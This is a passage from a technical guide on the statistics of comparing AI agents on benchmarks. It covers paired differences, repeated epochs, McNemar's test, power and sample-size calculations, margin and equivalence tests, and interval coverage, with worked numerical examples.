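The formulas from the previous section also apply to the differences, with $\rho_D$ in place of $\rho$. The design effect is $1 + (K-1)\rho_D$, and unlimited epochs reduce the variance by a factor of $1/\rho_D$.

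For two systems with the same ICC and the same total variance, $\rho_D$ follows from the ICC $\rho$ and the correlation $r$ between their success probabilities across tasks:

$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho(1-r)}{1 - \rho r}.$$

At $r = 0$, $\rho_D$ equals $\rho$. As $r$ approaches 1, $\rho_D$ falls to zero if the systems have some run-to-run noise. If they have none, $\rho = 1$ and $\rho_D = 1$ for every $r$ below 1, so running more epochs does not narrow the interval.

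| ICC of each system | $\rho_D$ at $r = 0$ | $\rho_D$ at $r = 0.5$ | $\rho_D$ at $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

A high ICC for each system's own score therefore doesn't settle whether repetition is worthwhile in a comparison.

### The running example, twice

Agents A and B each have $\sigma_b^2 = 0.175$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.075$, so the noise term is $0.15/K$. If their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, $\tau^2 = 0.35 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.035$. At a correlation of 0.5, $\tau^2$ is 0.175. The table gives the standard error of the difference in percentage points.

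| Comparison on 50 tasks | $\tau^2$ | $\rho_D$ | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, correlation 0.9 | 0.035 | 0.19 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.54 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Unpaired | n/a | n/a | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.4 |

For the close pair, running ten epochs nearly halves the standard error of the difference, although it narrowed the interval around A's own score by only 15%. Most of the uncertainty in A's score comes from which tasks the benchmark includes. That uncertainty is largely common to both agents, so it mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining uncertainty is mostly noise between runs, which averaging over more epochs reduces.

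This gain requires both pairing and extra epochs. The standard error is 8.5 points with ten epochs but no pairing, and 6.1 points with pairing but no extra epochs.

For the same number of runs, adding tasks still reduces the standard error more than adding epochs. With 500 runs per agent, the close pair's standard error would be 1.9 points for 500 tasks run once each, against 3.2 for 50 tasks run ten times each. For small increases, the choice hardly matters when $\rho_D$ is low. Doubling the tasks reduces the close pair's standard error from 6.1 to 4.3 points, and doubling the epochs reduces it to 4.7. When $\rho_D$ is 0.5, the standard error is 5.7 points after doubling the tasks and 7.1 after doubling the epochs.

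When new tasks are expensive, the cost formula for the best number of epochs also works with $\rho_D$, as long as the cost of a run includes running both agents once. If a new task costs as much as 100 single runs, the best number of epochs is about 15 for the close pair and between six and seven for the other pair.

The epochs should be spread over both systems, but evaluators often run a new agent many times and the baseline only once. For the close pair, ten epochs of A and one of B give a standard error of 4.8 points, because a single run does not average out any of B's noise. Splitting the same 11 runs per task into six of A and five of B gives 3.5 points.

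If the evaluator only wants to compare the agents on the benchmark's own 50 tasks, $\tau^2$ drops out and the variance is $(\sigma_{wA}^2 + \sigma_{wB}^2)/(nK)$. The standard error is then 5.5 points with one epoch and 1.7 with ten, whatever the correlation between the agents. For the close pair in the running example, the standard error is nearly the same even when the evaluator wants to generalise to other tasks, because the two agents' scores on any given task differ mostly by noise.

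### When epochs help

Repetition helps most when the two systems are close variants and the same tasks are hard for both, as with two checkpoints of one model or one agent with two versions of its prompt. Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software bugs. The noise part of the standard error was about six times the part due to the choice of tasks, which implies a $\rho_D$ of 1/37, or 0.03. With one result per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5, close to the 3.6 that the formula predicts for five epochs at that $\rho_D$. The agreement is only suggestive, because successive checkpoints are slightly different models and the size of the difference may have changed too.

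Wang's example of 100 true/false questions is the limiting case, where $\tau^2$ is zero. One model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and the other has a 61% chance. With one run of each model, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, too large to detect the one-point gap. With more epochs the standard error approaches zero, and the gap eventually becomes significant, even for the task population. About 190 epochs per question would reduce the standard error to half a point. The evaluator has to decide separately whether a one-point gap matters, by setting the minimum interesting effect.

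Wang adds that averaging measures only how often a single run succeeds. If users of these two models took a majority vote over many runs, both models would score 100%.

Extra epochs reduce the standard error of a difference much less when the two systems are good at different tasks. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rank laboratory experiments by their measured outcomes and scored each ranking by its correlation with the true order. On 46 of the 100 public tasks, at least one of the 13 agent configurations scored above 0.5 while another scored below zero. Across nine configurations with results on the same 86 tasks, 49% of the variance of single-run scores came from particular configurations doing well or badly on particular tasks, and 20% came from run-to-run noise. Overall task difficulty cancels when two configurations are compared on the same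 tasks, so only these two parts remain, and $\rho_D$ is about $49/(49+20) = 0.71$. Compared with a single epoch, unlimited epochs would cut the standard error of a typical difference by only 16%.

That estimate is rough because the noise share comes from repeated runs of one configuration, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, on 29 tasks, and four of those tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between runs. The estimate also averages over many pairs of systems, and two reasoning settings of the same model may well have a lower $\rho_D$ than two models from different companies.

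Sampling temperature also matters. On CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark, Wang found that most of the variation in the paired differences came from noise at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2. The total variation was about the same at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature again only reduced the part that repeated sampling could remove. Noise was the larger part at ordinary temperatures on most of the benchmarks Wang examined.

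### One run each: discordant tasks

With one epoch and pass/fail scoring, $D_i$ can only be 1, 0 or −1. The tasks that one system passes and the other fails are discordant tasks. Let $q_A$ be the share of tasks that only A passes and $q_B$ the share that only B passes. The observed difference is $q_A - q_B$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q_A + q_B - (q_A - q_B)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose B's six-point lead comes from six tasks that only B passes and three that only A passes. Then $q_A + q_B = 0.18$, the standard error is 5.9 points, and the interval around the lead is ±11.6 points. If the same lead came from 14 tasks that only B passes and 11 that only A passes, the standard error would be 10 points.

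*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items. It uses only the discordant tasks, which one system passes and the other fails. If the systems are equally good, each discordant task is equally likely to favour either one, so the evaluator calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be by chance. If $b$ discordant tasks favour one system and $c$ favour the other, the approximate form of the test compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with a chi-squared distribution.

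When discordant tasks are few, the evaluator should calculate the coin-flip probabilities exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a 20-instance case in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's failures and breaks one of its successes. The exact two-sided probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 is 20/512, or 0.039, while the approximate form gives 0.020. B's 6-to-3 lead has an exact probability of 0.51. With five or fewer discordant tasks, no split can be significant at the 5% level, since even 5 to 0 has a probability of 0.0625.

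The test does not use the tasks on which the systems agree, 11 of them in the 20-instance example, but their number still affects the size of the difference. An 8-to-1 split is a 35-point gain on 20 tasks and a 3.5-point gain on 200, and the test gives the same p-value for both.

McNemar's test applies only when each system is run once per task. Treating every epoch as a separate task repeats the pooling error. With ten epochs, the standard error for the running example would be too small by a factor of 1.6 at a correlation of 0.9 and 2.4 at 0.5. The evaluator should instead average the epochs on each task and use the $n$ paired differences. Comparing more than two systems requires a generalisation such as repeated-measures analysis of variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for two systems, this is equivalent to the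 paired t-test.

### Why one run cannot reveal the difference variance

Discordant tasks arise even when there is no true difference. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed items on a first run and eight on a second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11. Of the seven discordant items, four were rejected only on the first run and three only on the second. These disagreements were all noise, because $\tau^2$ is zero for two runs of one model.

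For two different systems, the expected share of discordant tasks is $\tau^2 + \sigma_{wA}^2 + \sigma_{wB}^2$, plus the square of the true average gap. If A and B are equally good on average, the close pair should disagree on about nine of 50 tasks, with about four fifths of the disagreement due to noise. If their correlation is 0.5 instead, they should disagree on about 16 tasks, with slightly less than half due to noise. A single run of each agent gives the total number of disagreements but can't show how many are due to noise.

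Two hypothetical pairs of agents illustrate the problem. In the first, both agents have a 50% chance of passing each task. In the second, both agents are deterministic, and each passes a random half of the tasks, chosen independently of the other's. Both pairs score about 50% and disagree on about half the tasks, and the standard error of the difference is 10 points for each pair, so no analysis of one run can tell the pairs apart. Running ten epochs would reduce the first pair's standard error to 3.2 points but leave the second's at 10.

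Larger statistical models have the same limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), on benchmarks that use language models as judges, warns that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor" and runs everything three times. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses records in which most combinations of task, model and scaffold (the software around the model) occur only once. Its statistical model therefore has to combine the highest-order interaction with run-to-run variation, because separating them requires repeated runs of the same combination.

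The correlation between two systems' single-run results is misleading for the same reason. It gives the correct paired standard error, and Miller recommends reporting it alongside the difference, but noise makes it lower than the correlation between the systems' success probabilities. For the running example's close pair, it would be about $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. A reader who mistook 0.63 for the correlation between success probabilities would underestimate the benefit of running more epochs.

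### Estimating the difference variance from repeated runs

With at least two epochs of each system, the evaluator can estimate $\sigma_{wA}^2$ and $\sigma_{wB}^2$ separately, as for a single score. The sample variance of the paired differences, $s^2(D)$, estimates $\tau^2$ plus the leftover noise, so

$$\hat\tau^2 = s^2(D) - \frac{\hat\sigma_{wA}^2 + \hat\sigma_{wB}^2}{K}.$$

Suppose agents A and B each attempt 50 tasks twice, and each gets one pass and one fail on eight tasks, so $\hat\sigma_w^2 = 0.08$ for both. Their pass rates differ by 0.5 on 14 tasks, eight in A's favour and six in B's. A passes twice and B fails twice on one other task, and the reverse happens on another. Their pass rates are equal on the remaining 34. A's overall pass rate is two percentage points higher, and $s^2(D)$ is 0.112. Subtracting $0.16/2 = 0.08$ leaves $\hat\tau^2 = 0.032$, which gives a $\rho_D$ of 0.17.

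The subtraction matters more here than for a single score, because $\tau^2$ is often small compared with the noise. Omitting it would give a $\tau^2$ of 0.112, three and a half times too high, and would make further epochs look much less useful than they are. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with five samples per question, using 1,000 real predictions per question as the truth. Without the correction, estimates of $\tau^2$ were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions, because adding questions does not remove a bias present in every question. Miller's procedure omits the subtraction, so Miller asks for earlier data with many epochs.

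Even the corrected estimate is imprecise on a small benchmark. In the 50-task example, its standard error is about 0.03, as large as the estimate. The 14 tasks with a half-point difference contribute almost nothing to the estimate because the subtraction cancels them. The estimate depends almost entirely on the two tasks where the agents disagreed completely and one where each agent had one pass and one fail.

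As with a single score, the interval itself needs no subtraction. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{s^2(D)/n}$, which is 4.7 points here. If the tasks come in families, Miller's clustered formula applies to the paired differences as it does to single scores. The correction may be smaller than for either score alone, since a codebase that neither agent can build produces no difference on any of its tasks.

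## Minimum interesting effects and statistical power

Whether a standard error is small enough depends on the size of the gap the evaluator needs to detect. With one epoch on each of 50 tasks, comparing the close pair of agents in the running example, whose success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9, gives a standard error of 6.1 points. That is small enough to detect a 30-point gap but far too large to detect a two-point gap.

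The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80% at the 5% significance level. It depends on the number of tasks, the number of epochs and the variances. The minimum interesting effect, $\delta$, is the smallest difference that would change a decision. Choosing $\delta$ is a judgement about the decision that benchmark results cannot settle. Jarmak advises engineers to distinguish statistical from engineering importance when designing an evaluation, and to calculate power before commissioning it. If the minimum detectable effect is larger than $\delta$, the evaluation will probably miss differences that matter.

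### Choosing the minimum interesting effect

Costs often determine the minimum interesting effect. Suppose agent B costs $2 more per job than agent A, and each completed job saves $40. B pays for itself only if its success rate is at least 5 percentage points higher, because 2/40 is 0.05. If switching to B adds another dollar per job, the break-even gap rises to 7.5 points. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to methods that use extra computation to check a model's answers. If a correct answer is worth one unit, the average gain per intervention has to exceed the intervention's cost in the same units.

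Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, defines the threshold $\delta$ as the smallest improvement that would justify preferring one system, given evaluation cost and operational risk, and wants evaluators to set it before the analysis. Risk can raise or lower $\delta$. A one-point difference may matter for an agent that handles payments, while a team with a dependable system may want a large improvement before replacing it.

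Medical researchers face the same choice when they plan clinical trials. In *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) say a definitive trial should be designed to detect a difference that at least one stakeholder group, such as patients or funders, considers important. They recommend asking stakeholders directly, or linking the outcome to a more familiar one. A benchmark evaluator could similarly ask an agent's users how many more tasks in a hundred another agent would have to complete for them to switch.

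Past improvements are a guide to which effect sizes are realistic. If new systems usually beat old ones by one point, a benchmark that can only detect gaps of five points or more will rarely detect an improvement. But past improvements don't show which effect sizes are important, and published estimates of them tend to be too large. According to *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis*, planning from a single published study, especially a small one, can lead to an overly optimistic estimate of the effect.

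Setting $\delta$ to whatever the design can detect is circular. The close pair's "interesting" gap would be 17 points with one epoch per task, 8.9 points with ten epochs, and 38 points on a benchmark of ten tasks run once, even though the decision is the same each time. Every design would have 80% power by construction, and the evaluator could present any failure to find a difference as evidence that no interesting difference exists. Cook and colleagues reject a similar practice in medicine, the "distribution" method, which typically sets the target difference just above the imprecision of the measurement. They also complain that many trials seem to base the target on convenience or the research budget.

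Choosing $\delta$ after seeing the results lets the evaluator pick a value that suits the preferred conclusion. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much language-model judges depend on the wording of their prompts, treats changes of less than 0.02 in its score as not practically meaningful. The paper discloses that this threshold was set after the first judge's results, so readers can at least give it less weight.

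### The minimum detectable effect

Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between two systems. Over imagined repeats of the evaluation, the observed difference roughly follows a normal distribution centred on $\Delta$, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, SE. The test finds a significant difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so power reaches 80% when that point falls on the significance cut-off:

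$$\Delta - 0.84\,\text{SE} = 1.96\,\text{SE} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta_{\min} = 2.80\,\text{SE}.$$

A true gap of 1.96 standard errors gives 50% power, because half of repeated evaluations would measure a gap below the significance cut-off. Reaching 90% power requires a true gap of 3.24 standard errors.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) is a pilot study of how stored AI memories drift between models. With 172 observations, its minimum detectable effect on its main measure of drift was about 0.033, but the observed effect was only 0.009. Detecting an effect that small would take 10 to 15 times as many observations. The paper therefore concludes that there may be no effect, or one too small for the study to detect.

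Multiplying the standard errors of the running example by 2.80 gives these minimum detectable effects, in percentage points:

| Comparison on 50 tasks | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, correlation 0.9 | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 22.6 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.6 |
| Unpaired | 28.0 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 23.4 |

No number of epochs brings the close pair's minimum detectable effect below 7.4 points. An evaluator with a $\delta$ of 5 points therefore needs more tasks. Putting $\delta$ in place of $\Delta_{\min}$ and solving for $n$ gives

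$$n = \left(\frac{2.80}{\delta}\right)^2\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma_{wA}^2 + \sigma_{wB}^2}{K}\right).$$

| Tasks needed for $\delta$ = 5 points | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.9 | 581 | 157 | 110 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 1,020 | 597 | 550 |

Running ten epochs per task instead of one cuts the number of tasks required for the close pair by almost three quarters, but raises the runs per agent from 581 to 1,570. Halving $\delta$ quadruples the number of tasks required, so a 2.5-point threshold would need about 2,320 tasks with one epoch each.

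These numbers apply to claims about the task population. For a comparison on the benchmark's own 50 tasks, the minimum detectable effect is 15.3 points with one epoch and 4.9 with ten, so ten epochs are just enough for a 5-point threshold. This comparison still needs a hypothesis test unless both systems give the same result every time, although Kotawala (2026) argues in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that a gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity that needs no test.

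### Miller's formula and its inputs

Miller gives the general version of the sample-size formula, with a separate number of epochs for each system and any choice of significance level and power:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right).$$

Here $\omega^2$ is $\tau^2$, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the within-task variances. $z_{\alpha/2}$ and $z_\beta$ are the 1.96 and 0.84 from the derivation above. Miller uses $\delta$ for the minimum detectable effect, which can mislead readers who use $\delta$ for the smallest gap worth finding.

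Miller's first example assumes that neither model has run-to-run noise and that $\omega^2$ is 1/9. The formula then gives 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, from which Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 comes from the arithmetic slip in the pairing example, and the correct value of 1/12 gives 727. If each model also had run-to-run noise, with a within-task variance of 1/6, and answered each question once, detecting the same gap would take about 3,630 questions.

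The second example assumes this noise and a fixed set of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. Miller calculates that going from one to ten samples per question reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With $\omega^2$ corrected, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so Miller's figures understate the benefit of resampling.

The variances have to come from earlier data, and small errors in them can greatly change the number of tasks required. In the previous section's 50-task example, the estimate of $\tau^2$ was 0.032, with a standard error of about 0.03. With ten epochs per task, a 5-point threshold requires about 151 tasks if this estimate is correct, but 245 if the true value is one standard error higher. Jarmak recommends adding a margin for this uncertainty, and Cook and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several plausible inputs.

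An evaluation needs even more tasks when they are related, because the formula assumes they are independent. Kotawala examined a 6.6-point gap between two models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Detecting a gap of that size would take 432 independent questions, but 13,621 after a correction for clustering by subject, because the gap came mostly from a few subjects. The correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider set, so it is too severe for a reader who cares only about those 14.

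Making many comparisons also increases the number of tasks needed. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 40 comparisons to at most 5%, an evaluator can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by 40. This raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors and, as Kotawala calculates, multiplies the required number of tasks by 2.11.

Online calculators can lead evaluators astray as well. Many are for two separate groups and return the number needed in each group. It's tempting to multiply that number by one minus the correlation between the two systems' results to allow for pairing. In Kotawala's example, with models at 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 questions when the right answer is 1,028. It forgets that both models contribute variance to the difference. (Kotawala also describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired,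 but its $\omega^2$ includes the covariance between the models.)

With one run per task, the disagreement rate is the only variance input needed. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* applies this to a 2-point gap between models scoring 80% and 82%. An unpaired comparison needs 6,039 questions, while a paired comparison needs 2,941 if the models agree on 85% of questions and 1,372 if they agree on 93%.

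### The six-task rule

The 2.80 rule relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when two systems disagree on only a few tasks. For single runs, the exact version of McNemar's test sets a hard floor. If $m$ tasks are discordant and all of them favour one system, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m.$$

Five discordant tasks that all favour one system are just too few for a significant result, as the previous section noted, but six give a p-value of 0.031. The smallest observed lead that can be significant is therefore six tasks, which is 12 points on a 50-task benchmark and 30 points on a 20-task benchmark.

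The lead usually has to be larger, because some discordant tasks favour the other system. With nine discordant tasks, about the number expected for the close pair, the split must be at least 8 to 1, a 14-point lead. With 16, about the number expected at a correlation of 0.5, it must be at least 13 to 3, a 20-point lead.

These are observed leads, and 80% power requires a larger true gap. In the best case, where B passes every task that A passes, a true 12-point gap on 50 tasks gives only 56% power, and 80% power requires a gap of about 15 points. Sethi makes the same assumption for a 60-task comparison, where six tasks equal 10 points. Power there is 7.9% for a true improvement of 5 points, 56% for 10 points and 90% for 15 points.

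A strong baseline can make a significant result impossible. Sethi tested several ways of checking and replacing a model's answers to improve its score on 60 school mathematics problems. The model had already solved 56, which left four to fix. Even a method that fixed all four would have produced a p-value of 0.125, so the experiment could not have shown a significant improvement. On a 50-task benchmark, the same is true whenever the baseline passes 45 or more tasks. Sethi recommends counting the baseline's failures before running the comparison.

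The six-task rule arises partly because the exact test is stricter than its stated 5% level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated actual false alarm rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. With 35 to 60 pairs, the exact test's rate averaged 2.1%. They prefer the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its rate averaged 3.7% in the same range and did not exceed 5% in any scenario. Under the mid-p test, five discordant tasks that all favor the same model give a p-value of 0.031, which lowers the smallest difference that can reach significance on 50 tasks to 10 points.

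Repeated runs avoid the floor because the evaluator tests the average difference on each task. B could show a significant lead by passing 30 tasks slightly more often than A, even if neither agent ever passed a task that the other always failed.

### Testing against a margin

A significant difference between A and B shows only that the gap isn't zero. An evaluator who will switch from A to B only if B leads by more than $\delta$ has to check where the whole confidence interval for B's lead lies relative to 0 and $\delta$. The table gives invented 95% intervals, with $\delta$ set to 5 points.

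| Interval for B's lead | Verdict |
|---|---|
| +7 to +15 | B is better by more than $\delta$ |
| +1 to +9 | B is better, but perhaps not by enough to matter |
| +1 to +4 | B is better, but by less than $\delta$ |
| −3 to +4 | No meaningful difference |
| −9 to +3 | B is not better by $\delta$, but A may be |
| −6 to +18 | Unresolved |

B's six-point lead from the previous section, with its interval of ±11.6 points, belongs in the last row. Huang describes a similar case, where one agent leads by four tasks after 100 and the threshold is 5 points. The lead is below the threshold, but the comparison is unresolved unless the interval also rules out a lead above 5 points.

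Proving that a gap exceeds $\delta$ takes more data than detecting a gap of $\delta$. The lower end of the interval must now clear $\delta$ instead of zero, so 80% power requires a true gap of $\delta + 2.80\,\text{SE}$. For the close pair on 50 tasks, that is 22 points with one epoch and 13.9 with ten. The number of tasks depends on how far the true gap $\Delta$ lies above the margin:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.80}{\Delta - \delta}\right)^2\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma_{wA}^2 + \sigma_{wB}^2}{K}\right).$$

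If B's true lead over A is 10 points, an evaluator needs 146 tasks with one epoch each to show that the lead exceeds zero, and 581 to show that it exceeds 5 points. If the true lead is 7 points, showing that it exceeds 5 takes about 3,630 tasks. If the true lead is exactly 5 points, the lower end of the interval is above 5 only 2.5% of the time, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know that a cheaper agent isn't much worse than another. This calls for a non-inferiority test, which the cheaper agent passes if the interval for its score minus the other agent's lies entirely above $-\delta$. If the agents are equally good, the test needs as many tasks for 80% power as a test to detect a gap of $\delta$.

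An equivalence test can support the stronger claim that neither system is meaningfully better. Its null hypothesis is that the systems differ by at least $\delta$, rather than that they are equal. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a lead of $\delta$ for A and one against the same lead for B. Both tests reject when the 90% interval (±1.645 standard errors) lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The table's 95% intervals are slightly stricter. If the systems are equally good, 80% power requires a standard error of at most $\delta/2.93$. For the close pair and a $\delta$ of 5 points, that takes 634 tasks with one epoch or 172 with ten, about 9% more than detecting a 5-point gap.

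Fifty tasks are too few for this claim. The close pair's 90% interval is ±10 points with one epoch and ±5.2 with ten, so it extends beyond ±5 points even if both agents get the same score.

When two systems get the same result on every task, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the systems may still differ. Sethi instead uses $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent tasks, as a 95% upper bound on how often the two systems disagree. This also limits how far apart their average scores can be. For 50 independent tasks, the bound is 5.8 points. In one of Sethi's experiments, a checking method had the same outcome as the unaided model in all 90 paired runs, but the runs covered only 26 distinct tasks, so the true difference could still have been as large as 10.9 points.

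An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, with three judges from one company, reported no meaningful effect on factuality questions. That null result did not hold up with 24 judges. The pooled effect was −0.057, and only four judges had estimates within the ±0.02 threshold.

### How low power exaggerates results

Low power also exaggerates the significant differences that evaluators find. Suppose B's true lead over A is 5 points and the standard error is 6.1 points, as for the close pair with one epoch. Power is then about 13%, and an observed gap must be at least 11.9 points to be significant, so any significant estimate is at least 2.4 times the size of the true lead. The table shows how the number of epochs changes this for the close pair on 50 tasks.

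| Epochs | Power for a true 5-point lead | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 11.9 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 35% | 6.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Unlimited | 47% | 5.2 points | 7.2 points |

With one epoch, about 2% of the significant results would also have the wrong sign, putting A ahead. Statisticians call an exaggerated effect size a Type M (magnitude) error and a reversed sign a Type S (sign) error. With 80% power, the average significant estimate is only about 12% too large.

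This matters most when people report only significant results. If ten teams each compared two agents with a true 5-point gap on their own 50-task benchmarks, perhaps one would find a significant difference, and that team would probably report a gap of around 15 points. Anyone who used that gap to plan the next evaluation would choose far too few tasks.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* advises against calculating power from the observed gap after the experiment. This treats a noisy and possibly exaggerated estimate as the truth, and it adds nothing to the p-value. Kotawala's resolution ratio, the number of questions in a benchmark divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size, has the same limitation, as Kotawala acknowledges. The ratio reaches 1 when the observed gap is 2.80 standard errors. It is useful mainly for showing how weak a barely significant result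 is. On the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, two models differed by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 and a ratio of about one half. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a new set of questions of the same size would give a significant result only about half the time.

### Power analysis since 2020

In 2020, Card and colleagues reported that researchers in natural language processing had largely ignored statistical power. They collected claimed improvements on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and compared their average size with the minimum detectable effect for a new system against the best one at the time. Some of their figures, in percentage points:

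| Test | Items | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

The typical claimed improvement on the three smallest tests was well below what those tests could reliably detect. They estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they examined had adequate power, and suggested expanding or retiring MRPC and SST-2.

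They also described how to estimate power by simulation, which suits small benchmarks because it does not need the normal approximation. The evaluator assumes a true gap and a rate of agreement between the systems, simulates thousands of sets of results, and runs the planned test on each. Power is the share of sets in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

Their analysis of accuracy used one set of predictions per model, so it did not include the number of epochs, which Miller's formula adds. The more recent agent benchmarks, with 20, 40 and 89 tasks, are also all smaller than WNLI, the smallest test set in the GLUE analysis. The smallest effects they can detect are tens of points when comparing single runs of dissimilar agents.

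Card and colleagues asked for the release of models or their predictions so that others could measure how often two systems agree. By 2026, Kotawala could download question-level results from public leaderboards. Of 40 comparisons between five small open models, 11 had a resolution ratio below 1. These included all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less, but none with gaps above 5 points. Among neighbouring pairs in the MMLU-Pro top ten, four of nine also had a ratio below 1, even with 12,032 questions.

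Some of those shortfalls don't matter, because the ratio uses the observed gap instead of a chosen $\delta$. The models ranked third and fourth on MMLU-Pro differed by 0.10 points and gave nearly identical results, so their gap counts as unresolved. But Kotawala's figures imply a 95% interval from about zero to 0.2 points. For any $\delta$ above 0.25 points, that is good evidence that the two models are equivalent on that benchmark.

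## Simulation studies of intervals with few tasks

The intervals in the previous sections use a normal approximation, which may be poor on a benchmark of 20 or 50 tasks. Statisticians judge an interval method by its coverage, the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value. If a method for 95% intervals has 85% coverage, its intervals miss the true value three times as often as they should.

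Researchers can't measure coverage directly on a real benchmark because they don't know an agent's true average on the task population. Instead, they choose a true average, simulate thousands of sets of results from it, calculate an interval from each set, and count how many intervals contain that average. The resulting coverage estimate holds only for the conditions they simulated.

### One score from independent tasks

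Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks with one run per task. For each size, they drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results from each rate, for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations.

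The usual interval fell short of its stated coverage, and even with 100 tasks it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all success rates, which hides large differences between them. With independent tasks and one run each, the exact coverage at a given rate follows from adding up binomial probabilities:

| Tasks | True average | Coverage of the usual interval | Coverage of the Wilson interval |
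|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| 20 | 95% | 63.9% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 50 | 95% | 92.0% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 50% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 95% | 87.7% | 96.6% |

For agents that score near 50%, like those in the running example, the usual interval works well even with 20 tasks. For an agent with a true average of 95%, the interval does worse with 100 tasks than with 50. If that agent passes 98 or more of the 100 tasks, which happens 12% of the time, the estimated standard error is so small that the whole interval lies above the true 95%.

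The Wilson interval avoids this by not trusting the observed score to supply the standard error. It contains every possible true average $p$ for which the observed score $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors of $p$, using the standard error that $p$ itself implies, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for $p$, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

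For an agent that passes 48 of 50 tasks, the usual interval runs from 90.6% to an impossible 101.4%, while the Wilson interval runs from 86.5% to 98.9%.

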